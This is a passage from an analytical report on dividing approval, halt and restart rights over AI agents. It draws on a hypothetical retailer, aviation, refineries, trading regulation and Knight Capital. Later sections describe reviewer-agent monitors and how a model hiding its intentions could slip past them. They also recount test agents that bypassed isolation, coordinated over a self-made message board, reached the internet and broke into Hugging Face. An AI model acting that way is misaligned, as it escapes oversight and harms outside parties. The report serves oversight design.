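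The retailer couldn't simply copy Claude Code's reviewer, which reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the documents the agent has read or the agent's explanations. This protects the reviewer from hidden instructions and persuasive excuses, but it would also see a $200,000 transfer without the forged invoice behind it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that fills part of this gap by recording which data each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, it reduced the share of one agent's attempts that ended in an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%.

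### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code give it full automatic approval more often than new users do, and they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models. New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, gave it full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when it starts working to when it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

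Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have moved from approving every step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and watching it. This is plausible, but the data also fit less reassuring explanations. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so they may have been more trusting from the beginning. They may also take on harder work, which needs more correction.

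Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate therefore mainly shows that users are following the work. It doesn't measure how many dangerous actions they missed, which the retailer would need to know about its supervisor.

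Supervision also decreases as tasks become more complex. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic concludes from these findings that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The argument is convincing for the retailer's refunds. It is weaker for supplier payments, because only 0.8% of the tool calls in the study appeared irreversible and nearly half came from software engineering, where people can usually test and undo a change. The study offers little guidance on how to supervise a single irreversible transfer of $200,000.

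### Watching without noticing

A person watching an agent has to be looking at the right moment to catch a mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes about a dozen people who supervised an agent that operates a computer. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical errors, people and agent together got 1 of 9 attempts wrong on one task, 5 of 10 on another, and 10 of 12 on a third. In one case the agent assumed that the user did not live in Washington. Only two participants noticed, one after a prompt from the software and the other because they happened to be watching.

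The participants also wanted to do other work while the agent ran, which is much of the reason for having an agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners monitored their agents more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. At the retailer, all four factors would lead staff to monitor a trusted agent less closely when it issues small refunds at three in the morning.

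People seem to pay closer attention after a bad experience. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people sometimes stopped an agent before it had done anything wrong, to prevent a mistake they might not be able to undo, particularly in tasks that an earlier error had forced them to repeat. In Li and colleagues' study, over 90% of the participants who perceived the risks reported being more cautious after experiencing the attacks. People who report more caution may not be better at detecting problems, but the finding is still a reason for the retailer to let supervisors practise on a deliberately faulty copy of the agent.

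Paying close attention is not always enough to stop an agent in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, includes cases where users regained control only after the consequential action had begun and others where the agent continued despite their attempts to interrupt it.

### Pilots who land anyway

If an aircraft coming in to land is outside set limits, for example on speed or rate of descent, the approach is unstable and airline policy requires a go-around. The pilots must break off the landing, climb away and try again. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and pilots go around in only about 3% of those, continuing the rest, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017).

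Pilots continue 97% of unstable approaches to a landing instead of going around, even though the rule is clear and they are on board themselves. *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) treats this as a question of psychology. Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, which probably contributes by making the limits seem overcautious. Going around is also dangerous, and ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, notes that pilots are more likely to lose control of the aircraft during a go-around than in other phases of flight.

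Continuing to land is still risky. Aviation Week's *Checklist* reports that in a 16-year study of aircraft that ran off the runway, a decision to go around might have prevented 83% of the cases. Just over half of those aircraft had flown a fully stable approach and became unstable only during the landing. Even pilots who followed the rule perfectly during the approach would have needed to keep watching and be ready to go around.

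The retailer's supervisor has similar incentives. A halt is certain to cause small problems, including late refunds, complaints and an explanation to the head of risk, while the loss it prevents is only a possibility. Suppose the company's rule is that three refunds to one account within an hour justify a halt. The first time the supervisor follows it, the account turns out to belong to a business customer that returned three items. The next time, the supervisor will be tempted to wait. The company can avoid relying on that decision by having the harness pause refunds automatically at the limit, so that they stay paused if the supervisor is inattentive or reluctant to act.

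### Riders who tried to help

Riders in the fatal escalator accident described earlier faced a much simpler decision, but none pressed the stop button. More than a dozen people passed Steven McCluskey at Davis station, and two of them tried briefly to help him, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). The station inspector had started work at 4:45 that morning and was going through the list of tasks for opening the station when McCluskey fell.

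Indifference is only part of the explanation. Perez cites research on camera footage from several countries that found at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. The two riders at Davis station pulled at the man when they could have stopped the machine. An employee who sees an agent refund the wrong customer could easily make the same mistake by correcting that refund by hand, thinking the problem is solved, and leaving the agent running. The retailer's instructions should therefore tell staff to consider halting the agent before they repair anything.

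Like the inspector, the retailer's operations supervisor has other duties throughout a shift, so a right to halt the agent doesn't mean that anyone is watching it. In the July 2026 accident on the same escalator, the rider just ahead of the victim pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that the transit authority publicly praised that rider. The retailer could also publicly praise a supervisor who halts the agent on reasonable suspicion, even when the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

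### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, he argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give false reassurance, make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, and let blame fall on the employee overseeing the algorithm. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

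Johann Laux, who helped draw the gate-and-switch distinction described earlier, accepted in a 2023 article that human overseers are unreliable. Green wants the algorithm and its oversight to be justified in advance, while Laux proposed designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail, so that the damage is limited. The two positions are compatible in practice.

The newer experiments support Green's warning against assuming that oversight works. A 13.6% catch rate would make a "human approval" requirement close to useless. But Hossain and colleagues more than halved unsafe approvals by changing what the approver saw, so the experiments don't support the stronger view that people can't do the job. It is therefore reasonable for the retailer to adopt Green's demand for evidence. It could plant test requests among the real ones to find out how often its finance manager catches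 a bad invoice.

### What each right costs the retailer

The dollar amounts, fault rates and running costs in this comparison are invented to illustrate how the choice depends on the catch rate and the speed of a halt.

Suppose it costs $2 to review a refund, so reviewing all 1,000 would cost $2,000 a day. Now suppose the refunds run without review, and once every 20 days the agent develops a fault and makes 60 bad refunds before the supervisor halts it. Each fault costs $9,000, which averages $450 a day. Monitoring costs another $300 a day, for a total of $750. Stop-go authority therefore saves $1,250 a day compared with reviewing every refund, even if the reviewers would have caught every bad one.

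The advantage disappears if the halt comes too late. The times below assume the usual pace of one refund every 86 seconds.

| Bad refunds before the halt | Time to the halt | Average loss a day | Total with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 hour 26 minutes | $450 | $750 |
| 227 | 5 hours 27 minutes | $1,700 | $2,000 |
| 333 | 8 hours | $2,500 | $2,800 |

If a fault can run through an eight-hour night, reviewing every refund becomes cheaper, at least if reviewers catch every bad one. If they catch only 60%, the break-even point rises to about 378 bad refunds, or nine hours. A fault that also speeds up the agent leaves the supervisor much less time. At one refund a second, the agent would reach 227 bad refunds, the break-even point with perfect reviewers, in under four minutes. The limit of one refund every 20 seconds suggested earlier would extend that to about 76 minutes. More frequent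 faults also make stop-go authority more expensive. It would cost $2,100 a day if a runaway happened every five days and produced the same 60 bad refunds each time.

These totals leave out isolated errors, such as one customer getting a refund for someone else's order. Review handles these better than halting, because a supervisor who halts the agent can't recover the money. But a reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves an average of $90 for each bad refund reviewed, so at $2 a review, about one refund in 45 would have to be wrong for review to cover its cost.

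For supplier payments, by contrast, approval works better than stop-go authority. If one payment in 500 is wrong and the company makes five payments of $200,000 a day, it loses one payment every 100 days, or an average of $2,000 a day. Reviewing each payment costs $20, or $100 a day. If the finance manager catches 60% of the wrong payments, the remaining losses average $800 a day, so the total cost with approval is $900 a day. Stop-go authority alone would save nothing on isolated errors, because the money has gone by the time anyone notices. It would help only against a fault that affects several payments in a row.

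The 60% is invented, but it is close to the 59.6% of overreach that Yan's participants blocked. It also falls between the 45% and 76% of unsafe requests that people refused with the most basic and the best screens that Hossain and colleagues tested. None of these participants were finance staff checking invoices, so the true figure could be well outside that range. The table below also applies the lower rates from Anthropic's experiment.

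| Share of wrong payments caught | Review | Average losses that get through | Total a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 60% | $100 | $800 | $900 |
| 17%, as with testers early in a session | $100 | $1,660 | $1,760 |
| 13.6%, the testers' average | $100 | $1,728 | $1,828 |
| 5%, as with testers after 50 or more prompts | $100 | $1,900 | $2,000 |

At a 5% catch rate, approval saves exactly what it costs. A finance manager who reviews five requests a day is unlikely to tire enough for her catch rate to fall that low, but she might if the company also sent her the refunds. If reviewing 1,000 routine requests a day cut her catch rate from 60% to 13.6%, losses on supplier payments would rise by $928 a day. The total cost of reviewing refunds would then be nearly $3,000 a day, because the extra reviews would also weaken the control on the transfers that most need it.

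By the same arithmetic, it is worth spending more on reviewing each supplier payment. If a half-hour review at $60 raised the catch rate to 80%, the total would fall to $700 a day. Adding a second approver who also caught 60%, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, would raise the combined rate to 84% and bring the total to $520. But two people looking at the same forged invoice will often make the same mistake, so the second approver should check the account through a different source, such as by phoning the supplier on a number already in its records.

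Daily averages also make the losses look smoother than they are. If approval stops 60% of the $200,000 losses, the retailer would still have one about every 250 days, compared with about every 100 days without approval. A company that would struggle to absorb one such loss has reason to pay for more review than the averages justify. A bad day of refunds is unlikely to threaten it.

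## How companies divide the rights among their staff

The retailer's calculations hold only if the person reviewing a supplier payment can recognize a bad one and has no reason to approve it. The same applies to the people who halt and restart the agent. A company dividing these rights has to consider what each candidate knows, what they gain while the agent keeps running, and what they risk by interfering.

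### What each person knows and stands to lose

Six kinds of staff could plausibly hold rights over the retailer's agent. In the table below, the business owner is the manager whose work the agent does, and the system owner is the engineer who maintains the agent and its harness.

| Who | What they know | What pulls on their judgment | Rights that suit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the clerk) | The task they gave the agent | They want the work finished | Stopping their own run |
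| Business owner (the finance manager) | The suppliers, contracts and budget | She answers for wrong payments and for late ones | Approving payments |
| System owner | How the software works and what changed last | An outage reflects badly on them, especially if their own update caused it | Repairing the agent |
| Security team | Signs of attack and stolen credentials | Managers blame them for breaches but not for late refunds | Halting any agent |
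| On-call engineer | Whether the software is running | They want to restore service and go back to bed | Halting at night |
| Compliance staff | The law and the company's policies | They gain little from the agent's speed | Halting, and agreeing to rule changes |

The security team would probably halt the agent more often than necessary. The retailer can tolerate that, because an unnecessary one-hour halt delays only about 42 refunds. It is more dangerous for the person who decides on restarts to be biased towards running the agent. An engineer whose update caused the fault has a motive to believe the repair worked, and so does one who got up at 3 a.m. to make it. The head of risk is a better choice for deciding on restarts, because that person neither maintains the agent nor answers its customers.

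The finance manager has mixed incentives, because she answers for any payment to a fraudster but also gets the phone calls when suppliers' money is late. She is still the right approver, because an engineer could confirm that a payment request was well formed without knowing whether the packaging supplier had really changed banks.

The person who knows most about a problem may have no right to approve, halt or resume the agent's actions. Perez separates the authority to stop a system from the question of whose knowledge counts in deciding to stop it. The clerk may be the first to notice that this month's packaging invoice came from an unfamiliar email address, and the company needs a way to get that observation to someone who can act on it.

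### The refinery rule

California's safety rule for oil refineries, published by the state's Department of Industrial Relations, gives people in the clerk's position a formal role. It requires every refinery to adopt stop-work procedures that let any employee, including a contractor's, refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious injury. Any employee may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down, partly or completely, because of a process safety hazard such as a leak. The operator may order the shutdown, and the clause does not require a manager's consent.

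The rule lets many people speak up but only a few order a shutdown. A mistaken or abrupt refinery shutdown can do far more damage than stopping an escalator, which anyone may do, so the rule reserves emergency operations for qualified operators. The employer must define "qualified" and test for it. The refinery's operating procedures must also state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown. An operator who sees one of those conditions can then follow a written instruction, which is easier than defending a personal judgment.

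Refineries must document every recommendation to shut down and every shutdown. Employees may also report hazards anonymously, and the employer must answer written reports in writing within 30 days. The rule doesn't expressly require a written answer when an operator turns down a recommendation to shut down. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025) proposes amendments that keep the wording of the stop-work clauses but add that an employer need not accept the recommendations of employee representatives. The right to recommend therefore guarantees only that a recommendation is heard, and a company that copies it should also record why the decision-maker rejected a recommendation.

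After an operator's unplanned shutdown of a unit, the refinery must complete a safety review before hazardous material returns to the equipment. The review confirms that repairs meet their specifications, procedures are in place and affected staff have been trained. It must involve experienced employees, including one who currently works in the unit. This resembles the arrangement suggested earlier for the retailer, in which the head of risk consults the supervisor before a restart but doesn't need the supervisor's consent.

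Since halting refunds is much safer than halting a refinery, the retailer could let every employee halt the agent. Suppose it has 200 employees and each mistakenly halts the agent for an hour once a year. About 8,400 refunds would be late, only 2.3% of the year's total, but the head of risk would have to examine 200 restarts. The refinery's arrangement would probably suit the retailer better: any employee could phone the supervisor to recommend a halt, and the supervisor would decide at once and note the reason.

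### How trading firms share control of an algorithm

A trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone checks them, so securities regulators require automatic limits. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them under Rule 15c3-5, which covers firms that can trade directly on an exchange. The SEC explains the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). A firm's software must reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset limit on total exposure, fall outside set bounds on price or size, or appear to duplicate other orders. The firm must also allow only authorized people to use its trading systems.

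A person may carry out these checks only if the whole trade is manual. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives its staff's views, uses the example of a broker on the exchange floor who takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person. If any electronic system helps to execute the order, the checks must be automatic. The limits must also be under the firm's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who reaches a credit limit during the day can't raise it. Likewise, a clerk who wants the retailer's agent to issue a $400 refund should not be able to raise the agent's limit.

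The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires similar limits and also a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To cancel only some orders, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client produced each one. The kill function can't reverse completed trades, just as halting an AI agent can't recall a refund that the bank has already paid.

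The regulation divides the rights over an algorithm among several people. A person designated by senior management must authorize each new algorithm and each substantial update. While the algorithm runs, the trader in charge and a separate risk function both monitor it. The risk function doesn't report to the trader and can challenge them. Alerts must reach both within five seconds of the event.

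Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with the people who do. Without this provision, a compliance officer who suspected market manipulation might have to ask the trader profiting from the algorithm to switch it off. Contact is weaker than access because it depends on someone else answering and agreeing. The retailer could easily give its compliance officer a stop button, since the officer's mistakes would cost little.

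The regulation also specifies who may restart a system. A firm must count how many times an algorithm repeats a strategy and automatically disable the system when the count reaches a set number. The system then stays disabled until a designated staff member turns it back on. The clause sets no standard of evidence for doing so, so that person could comply without investigating.

### Knight Capital

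Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of faulty software, although Rule 15c3-5 was already in force. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In the last days of July, a technician installed new code on Knight's order-routing servers but missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

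After the market opened at 9:30, old code on the eighth server began sending orders without accounting for those that had already gone through. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of new ones. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits and wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders.

Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and they began making the same error as the eighth. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders, and the eventual loss averaged more than $10 million a minute over that period.

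Knight did not require anyone to approve the installation or give anyone instructions to halt the system, and either right could have saved it. It could also have built an automatic stop, since it already had one for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. The SEC found that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without such guidance, engineers tend to look for the cause first, as they do on any other day. The retailer's on-call engineer therefore needs a written instruction to halt the agent before diagnosing the problem.

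Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by limiting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding an item to a checklist. The SEC criticized Knight for preventing only the exact problem that had occurred. A company that writes new rules after an agent fails can easily make the same mistake. If the retailer responded to wrong refunds only by adding a check on refund accounts, it could still have another agent, such as one that issues loyalty points, that nobody has the right to stop.

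### Who may loosen the rules

Nobody should be able to loosen a rule unless they have the authority to approve everything the change would let through. Suppose the finance manager has a long queue, and an engineer changes the rule for supplier payments from "ask" to "allow". Five payments go out without review, and the engineer has in effect approved $1 million, although the company would not have let an engineer approve even one of them. By the same test, raising the automatic refund limit from $150 to $500 requires the authority to approve as much as $500,000 a day.

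The European Commission requires firms to record who made and who approved each material change to their trading software. ESMA, which coordinates European securities regulators, gives changes to controls, such as new thresholds, alert triggers and kill-switch logic, as examples of such changes in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing advises that trading, risk and compliance staff set the limits together, with support from IT.

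ESMA also distinguishes a hard block from one that a trader or trading desk can lift. Traders may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, until risk and compliance staff have helped to review the limit behind it. They also may not get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. The EU regulation allows a narrow exception for a single urgent trade if the risk function verifies it and a designated person authorizes it. The retailer could make the same kind of exception when a supplier needs to be paid within the hour, without switching off the rule for every other supplier.

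Small changes can add up to a large one. If the retailer raised its refund limit by $25 a month, the limit would reach $450 after a year, though no single increase would have seemed worth a meeting. ESMA warns of the same drift in trading models that firms adjust frequently. The remedy is to compare each proposed limit with the last one that anybody properly reviewed. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, expects firms to record why they adjusted a limit and to make sure that temporary limits revert, according to its *Market Access Rule*. A temporary rule change in the retailer's harness should likewise have an expiry time, because people forget to reverse such changes.

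Agent products are less strict. In GitLab, changing a tool's approval mode for a whole group requires the Owner role, while a project's Maintainers can change it for that project. An Owner can change "Always Ask" to "Always Allow" without a second person's agreement, then use the agent under the new rule. GitLab does handle technical failure cautiously, giving the agent no tools if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing.

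The retailer could let any one of several managers tighten a rule alone but require two people to loosen it. If a rule is mistakenly tightened, somebody will soon complain about the delay, but nobody complains about a rule that is too loose until money goes missing. The harness should also ignore any user-created "don't ask again" setting, because a busy clerk would probably use it.

### Named approvers, owners and sponsors

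Most of the evidence on what companies now do with agents comes from firms that sell the controls. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* describes an approval step in Jira, software that many companies use to track tasks. A task that reaches the step waits until a named person approves or declines it, and Jira records who decided and when. Only Atlassian's Premium and Enterprise plans include the step, but companies on cheaper plans can restrict who may move a task forward.

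Pausing a task in Jira doesn't necessarily stop the payment. Atlassian notes that a company sets the permissions for an outside agent's own tools separately, so if the retailer's agent had bank credentials, it could pay the packaging supplier while the Jira task was still waiting for the finance manager. To prevent this, the retailer would have to make its harness check for the Jira approval before releasing the payment.

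Products also differ on whose identity an agent uses. A Jira agent acts on behalf of a person and can access only what that person can. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular says he prefers to give the agent its own identity, with permissions for its specific task.

Separation of duties can fail whether an agent has its own identity or runs under an employee's login. Suppose the retailer's agent has its own identity, and the clerk starts a run and then approves the payment it proposes. Software that compares the two names will let the payment through, because "payments agent" differs from the clerk's name. If the agent instead runs under the finance manager's login, every payment it requests appears to come from her, so she would be approving her own requests. The harness therefore has to record both the agent and the person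 who started it, and count that person as the requester.

Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* describes a new kill switch that links each action to the person who invoked the agent, the agent's identity and the product owner accountable for it. JetStream says a customer can stop one agent without disturbing the others, reverse the halt later, and see who stopped the agent and why. This is a vendor's announcement, so it is better evidence of what customers want than of how well the switch works.

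Naming an accountable person helps only if the name is kept up to date. A company can record two people for each agent: an owner, who maintains it, and a sponsor, the manager who wanted it and answers for its results. At the retailer, the sponsor for supplier payments would be the finance manager. If the engineer who built the agent leaves, the finance manager still knows the agent exists and can demand a new owner. If both leave, the agent could go on paying suppliers with nobody responsible for it. Sherlock recommends credentials that expire, so that agents don't run forever. If only a current owner or sponsor can renew the credentials, an abandoned agent will eventually stop.

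It is hard to tell how many companies do any of this. JetStream's chief executive, Raj Rajamani, said that only 17% of organizations run AI at production scale and blamed a lack of trust and control. The announcement gives no source or method for the figure, and even an accurate figure wouldn't show how many companies have named an owner for each agent.

IT Brew notes that when a company rents its agent from a software vendor, it isn't obvious whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer may halt it. For trading firms, ESMA says the contract should let the firm suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. Firms don't always keep that kind of control, and FINRA has found brokers that let a trading venue set financial limits on their orders without the broker's involvement. Before signing, the retailer should check that its supervisor can halt a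 rented agent at night without calling the vendor.

### One agent approving another's request

A second agent would be a quick and cheap approver, but a poor substitute for the finance manager, because it could accept the same forged invoice as the first. If the same engineer set up both agents with the same model and supplier records, the second would also lack the independence that the EU requires of trading monitors.

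Agents may also influence one another in ways that nobody planned. Perez cites an investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up themselves. Those agents were in a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, so an ordinary payments agent is much less likely to do this. But a company can't assume that the official form is the only channel between its requesting and approving agents.

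An agent could also approve payments without anyone intending it. Suppose a finance manager's assistant agent works through her inbox with her permissions. It finds a request to approve $200,000 and approves it, and the log shows her name. To prevent this, the approval should require a step that none of her agents can complete, such as a confirmation on her phone.

A second agent can still be useful if it can only refuse a payment or refer it to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, automated reviewers caught far more dangerous commands than tired testers did, so the retailer would lose a good check if it used none. If the second agent wrongly refused 0.4% of supplier payments, the rate at which Anthropic's reviewer blocked ordinary tool calls, it would delay about one payment every 50 days.

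### Deputies and nights

Round-the-clock supervision is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so the retailer would need at least five supervisors working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays. Most companies of this size would probably put an engineer on call at night instead. The European Commission requires trading firms to test their contact procedures periodically, including those used out of hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. The retailer could run the same test by phoning its on-call engineer at three in the morning. If the engineer took 30 minutes to answer, a faulty agent working at its usual pace would send out about 21 wrong refunds, worth $3,150, in that time.

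A deputy needs their own login and a written grant of authority with a start and end date. If the finance manager gives her deputy her password when she goes on holiday, the log will record the deputy's approvals as hers. The deputy must not approve payment of any invoice they entered, so the retailer needs a third person who can approve those supplier payments. A deputy who approves a restart shouldn't be the engineer who repaired the agent.

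Extra duties can weaken a right without anyone formally changing it. If the retailer also makes its on-call engineer responsible for the warehouse systems, that engineer still has the right to halt the agent but is less likely to answer in time. California's refineries must assess the effects of any change lasting longer than 90 days before they reduce staffing or increase an employee's responsibilities by 15% or more. An office doesn't need a formal assessment, but whoever changes the rota should ask who will halt the agent afterwards.

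Very small companies can't separate every duty. If the retailer had only three office staff, it should still make sure that whoever enters an invoice doesn't approve its payment, because one dishonest or careless person could otherwise cost the company $200,000. It could give all three the right to halt the agent.

### Protecting people who halt in good faith

Suppose the supervisor's bonus depends on issuing 95% of each day's refunds within ten minutes. A two-hour halt would make about 76 refunds late, or 7.6% of the day's total. The supervisor would miss the target even if every other refund were on time, whether or not the agent was faulty. The company should exclude halted hours from the bonus calculation.

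California's refinery rule addresses this problem. At least every five years, a refinery must assess its safety culture, including whether its procedures effectively stop incentive schemes from discouraging hazard reports. The stop-work clauses grant authority without mentioning discipline, so a company that borrows them should add protection against it. The retailer could promise not to penalize anyone who had reasonable grounds for a halt at the time, even if the agent turns out to be working properly. The supervisor could also write a short note of the reason when halting the agent, which would help distinguish an honest mistake from an attempt to sabotage a colleague's project.

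A written promise may mean little if the supervisor reports to a customer-service director whose own target is fast refunds. The EU addresses this problem in trading by requiring that monitors not report to the trader. The retailer may not want to reorganize its operations department for one agent, but it could have the head of risk, instead of the supervisor's own boss, review each halt. Regulators have used both rules to try to protect people who intervene, but neither rule is evidence that staff then halt more readily.

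### The retailer's table of rights

EU law requires companies to assign people to oversee certain high-risk AI systems, but even where no law requires it, a retailer would want to write down who holds each right. The division below assumes an operations supervisor is on duty during the day and evening and an engineer is on call at night.

| Decision | Who holds the right | Deputy or cover | Who may not decide |
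|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier $200,000 | Finance manager | Deputy finance manager until eight, then the request lapses | The person who entered the invoice or started the run, and any agent |
| Refund up to $150 | Nobody for each refund, because a standing approval covers them | The harness enforces the daily limit of $165,000 | The agent, for anything above the limits |
| Refund above $150, or to an account that has already received several | Customer-service team leader | Waits until morning | The employee who is handling the claim |
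| Recommend a halt | Any employee or contractor | The on-call engineer takes calls at night | No restriction |
| Halt refunds, supplier payments or both | Supervisor on duty, security team or compliance officer | On-call engineer at night, and an automatic pause after three refunds to one account within an hour | No manager may forbid a halt |
| Restart after a fault | Head of risk, after consulting whoever halted the agent | Named deputy | The engineer who made the repair |
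| Restart after a false alarm | On-call deputy of the head of risk, at the supervisor's request | Head of risk | The supervisor alone |
| Tighten a rule | Finance manager, supervisor or system owner, alone | Their deputies | Any agent |
| Loosen a rule or switch on automatic approval | Finance manager and head of risk together | None, so the change waits for both | Anyone who would use the agent under the new rule |
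| Install a new version of the agent or harness | A manager whom the directors designate, after a second engineer checks the installation | Named deputy | The engineer who wrote the change |

One Sunday at three in the morning, three refunds go to the same account and the harness pauses all refunds. The on-call engineer wakes up and sees nothing obviously wrong, but doesn't have the right to restart refunds. If the head of risk's deputy is also on call and needs half an hour to check, about 21 customers wait a little longer. If nobody with the right to restart is available until nine, about 250 customers wait for a total of $37,500 in refunds. They would still get their money, so the retailer might reasonably decide not to pay a second person to be on call every weekend.

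## How AI developers use these rights over their own agents

AI developers use agents in their own research. The agents write software and launch experiments. They also take tests of their hacking ability, often without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The most detailed public account of who may approve, halt and restart these agents comes from OpenAI, which wrote most of it after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

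### A reviewer agent in place of the employee

When an OpenAI employee uses the company's coding agent, another agent usually reviews the actions that need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. The coding agents took 9,280 of them inside their sandboxes, where actions need no approval. Under manual approval, an employee would have had to decide on each of the other 720. A reviewer agent instead approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked a person.

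In tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went beyond its user's wishes, for example by weakening security. OpenAI used invented cases because its real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so the figure doesn't measure how many get through in practice. The reviewer sees only requests to act outside the sandbox. A model hiding its intentions could make such a request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox without asking.

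By October 2026 OpenAI required this review for all internal use of its coding agent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). No named person approves most of these actions, so the company relies on noticing trouble and halting it.

### Three warnings before the break-in

The agents behind the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The company intended them to work separately, without internet access.

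Agents in earlier training runs had already bypassed both limits. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the staff as having determined this themselves. If they could only advise on a halt, they needed to know who could order one. An alert about hacking is also easy to dismiss when a hacking test triggers it.

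On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a software service they shared. An alert the next day led responders to signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. These were sensible steps in a halt, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board, which two groups of their colleagues had seen, and they treated the incident as a security fault in the service.

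OpenAI staff closed the weaknesses they had found. On 6 July the rebuilt service blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses, so a quick check would have suggested that the repair worked. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 GMT on 8 July agents reached the internet through a different weakness. Like Knight Capital after its 2011 trading error, OpenAI had fixed only the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents were still looking for a way out.

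The alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and a third on 19 July, all came at a weekend. That may be chance, but weekends are when a company is most likely to depend on whoever is on call.

### Nine days to find the source

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into servers at Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face's own "security team and agents" detected and stopped the activity there. Perez notes that they did so without knowing where the intrusion came from. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data were affected.

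OpenAI discovered its own role through the 19 July alert about unusual activity on its internal systems. The next day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI took four days from the public announcement, and nine from the first break-in, to trace the attack to its own agents.

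Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its servers but couldn't halt them, and OpenAI, which could, didn't know what they had done. The retailer's bank may likewise notice a faulty agent before the supervisor does, so the bank should have the phone number of whoever is on duty to halt it.

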